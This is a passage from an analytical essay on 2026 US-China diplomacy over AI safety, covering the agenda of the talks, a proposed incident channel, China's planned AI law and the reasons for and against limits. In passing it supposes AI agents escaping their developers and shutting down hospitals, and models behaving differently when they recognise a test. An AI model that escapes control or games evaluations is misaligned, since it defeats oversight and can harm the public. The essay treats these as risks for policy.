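American officials have described the agenda in more detail than Chinese officials, and their description has changed. In May, Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. By late September he was also mentioning AI agents that nobody can control, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent added in a speech on 10 November that the two countries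 expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

| Subject | American officials | Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | The main aim in May | Xi called for joint work against misuse in September |
| Loss of control | A possible subject, Bessent said in September | Xi said that AI must develop under human control |
| Tests before release | An expected exchange of methods, Bessent said in November | Not in the September announcement |
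| Incidents | A direct channel | A direct channel |
| Global rules | Trump opposes them | The foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role |

Chinese experts had asked for two of these items before the governments announced them. On 12 May, the day before Trump's visit began, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrower steps, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University's centre for AI governance, made similar proposals two days later. These experts could therefore have influenced the governments. But nuclear powers have used hotlines since the 1960s, and the Americans could have proposed one independently.

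Like the case against missile defences, Xiao's argument for the channel appeals to each country's own security. She warned that one government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an American company's agent escaped and shut down Chinese hospitals, for example, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington was responsible. A prompt warning from Washington could prevent retaliation, but a government that had ordered an attack might send the same warning. The channel would work better if experts from both countries had already agreed on what evidence distinguishes an accident from an attack.

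Governments also can't report an escaped AI agent they don't know about. Missile crews answer to their government, but a company may notice an escape before any official does and have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

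At a Brookings Institution discussion in October, James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a model for now. He said the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data such negotiations need (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). The negotiators of 1972 could count interceptors and launchers, but dangerous AI capability has no agreed unit of measurement. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggested technical exchanges that would not require restraint from either country. They could cover questions that are more for scientists than for diplomats: how to measure the risk of losing control, how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build test environments that models cannot escape.

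### China's answer to the call to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to advance their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Two days later the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to People's Daily Online's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development and did not say whether China would slow down if American companies did.

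On the same day, China published the third version of its own safety framework. The ministry may therefore have objected less to the idea that AI is dangerous than to hearing it from American companies that wanted to change the pace of AI development while they were ahead.

Zhu Guangya had objected to the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 on similar grounds. Chinese AI companies were also catching up in 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 15 per cent behind American ones on benchmark scores early in the year, 9 per cent behind in May and 3 per cent behind in October. A general halt in May would have left Chinese companies three times as far behind as one in October. Benchmarks can hide a lead when all the best models score close to full marks, but a government that believed these figures had good reason to wait.

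The Chinese experts the state press interviewed later that month discussed managing risks rather than slowing down. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's, distinguished competition over chips and models from shared risks such as cyberattacks, biological risks and losing control of AI agents. Zhou Bo, of the same centre, said that uncertainty about AI's possible harms can heighten fears, and that this makes talks more important.

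The AI scientists' position is somewhere between Amodei's and the ministry's. Zeng Yi has signed an appeal for a pause, but the IDAIS signatories have asked only that developers stop or delay particular models until they can show the models are safe. A Chinese scientist could support that request without endorsing a general slowdown led by American companies.

### The planned AI law

On 3 November 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*, 2026). The agency also set out measures that day to deal with AI's effect on jobs, including better social security, according to the business outlet Yicai. Ministers who want an AI law may therefore have other problems in mind besides losing control of AI.

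The phrase "whole life cycle" could still be important because existing rules mostly cover services offered to the public, while standards for the whole life cycle could also cover training, internal use and the release of weights. But many Chinese standards are voluntary, and companies would have to follow these only if the government made them mandatory or a law referred to them.

Earlier plans for a law stalled. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law for submission to the national legislature, but the 2025 plan replaced it with a vaguer promise of legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023. It would require developers to get a licence for any kind of AI on a "negative list". Depending on what the list included, this would give the state the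 power the IDAIS scientists want it to have. The model law is only a proposal, and no official draft appears to be public.

A law would also take time. China's Data Security Law took effect about 14 months after its first reading in the summer of 2020. At that pace, a bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect in March 2028. The internet regulator could act sooner by adding a test to its existing registration procedure.

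### Who represents China

| Process | Named on the Chinese side | Known part played by AI safety scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential summits | Xi | None. No list of his advisers on AI is public. |
| New York talks | He Lifeng | None |
| AI dialogue | Nobody | Not known |
| Incident channel | Nobody | Not known |
| AI law | The planning agency | Not known |

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (2026). Sun had said before the Washington summit that the two countries still needed to identify the responsible departments, and that several might have to coordinate.

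Economic officials have led the talks for both sides so far, so AI is one item alongside tariffs, farm goods and chips. He Lifeng and Bessent can trade concessions across these subjects, but neither is an expert on whether a model can escape its developer's control. Sun wanted regular discussions between officials and technical experts. If the two countries exchange testing methods, someone will have to explain the tests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, are obvious candidates. Including them in a delegation would be the first public sign that safety scientists have a part in the talks.

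Company executives' access to officials is better documented, but on a narrower question. The commerce ministry discussed limits on foreign downloads with some of their companies. No company is known to have taken part in the talks with Washington.

Security experts may also have influence. During Trump's May visit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, published an essay on AI risk. According to Concordia AI's summary, the essay warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and cited the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Scientists can evidently reach the security establishment through a published report, without a meeting or a Chinese intermediary. However, the essay may not have reached Xi, and he may not share its priorities.

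The scientists' best way to influence the law may be through the planning agency, which is also the most likely sponsor of CnAISDA. The agency could ask the association to comment on a draft, though its main responsibility is the economy and it would also hear from companies.

### Reasons for and against limits

In the ABM case, the scientists probably gave Soviet leaders who already wanted an agreement a better reason to accept a particular one. Whether Chinese scientists can do the same depends on what else their leaders want.

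China's leaders have several reasons to favour some limits on AI. The party wants control over it, and criminals with capable models could attack Chinese networks as easily as American ones. Uncontrolled releases also cause trouble abroad. Bessent has already complained that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Beijing also had an economic reason for talks, because it faced problems at home and wanted to extend the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls.

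Concern for its reputation puts less pressure on China now than it did in 1996, because the United States is more reluctant than China to accept global AI rules. In Shenzhen, Xi urged joint work on AI security risks while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump said he would not allow strong rules meant to suppress the technology. Xi can therefore call for coordination with little risk that Washington will accept and ask him to restrain Chinese companies, so his appeals are weak evidence of what he would agree to.

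The reasons against limits are mostly economic and strategic. The government wants nearly universal adoption of AI agents by 2030, and its companies are close to catching up. Open models win foreign users, and Zhou Bo presents them as part of China's help for the developing world. A military advantage may also be at stake, and neither country can yet check whether the other is secretly training a more capable model.

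Chinese leaders would also resent limits that Washington designed, because they care about equality with the United States, as Soviet leaders did. Cai said that China would not accept "being folded passively" into American frameworks for assessing risk.

The design of a limit would affect this calculation. A general freeze would keep Chinese companies behind. A threshold would restrict only models above a certain capability, until their developers proved them safe. The leading companies, most of them American, would reach the threshold first, and Chinese companies could keep catching up until they reached it too. The IDAIS scientists proposed thresholds for safety reasons, but they could tell Chinese leaders that a threshold also suits a country in second place. Panofsky made a similar appeal to Chinese weapons designers in 1988, in support of the ABM Treaty. The argument would no longer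 apply if China took the lead, and it requires an American government willing to stop its own companies first.

On balance, these reasons favour talks, an incident channel and precautions against criminal misuse. Scientists could shape the details of these measures, much as the Pugwash scientists may have shaped the ABM Treaty. The leaders' other aims give them little reason to accept a binding limit on frontier models, so most of the motive would have to come from the scientists. No Cold War case clearly shows that scientists can motivate leaders in this way.

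### How the window could close

Chip controls are the most immediate threat. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Xi still met Trump, so this dispute alone did not end the talks. But a government that believes Washington is trying to hold back its AI industry will look for the same motive in safety proposals. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the improvement in relations.

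American officials have given Beijing other reasons for suspicion. In July, Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, recommended AI talks as a way to learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities, and spoke of "how to exploit" those vulnerabilities. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American companies needed to keep their technological lead. On the day of the new chip restrictions, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman was asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains and criticised "closed and exclusive small circles", according to China News Service's *关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

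Scientific contact is also vulnerable because a good test of whether a model can break into a computer network or help make a biological weapon contains information about how to do so. Officials who want to protect such knowledge may forbid the exchanges that would make the dialogue useful, as Congress in effect did with the nuclear laboratories after the Cox Report. Cai warned in May against using AI security as an excuse to restrict scientific exchange and the movement of researchers. The American blacklisting of BAAI had already made some contacts riskier.

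Successful talks could also end this opportunity, if officials come to feel that they have dealt with the problem. The experts at Brookings hoped that the next round would produce a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about incidents. Both would be useful, but they would also let Trump and Xi point to a result from four meetings without requiring either leader to restrain any company.
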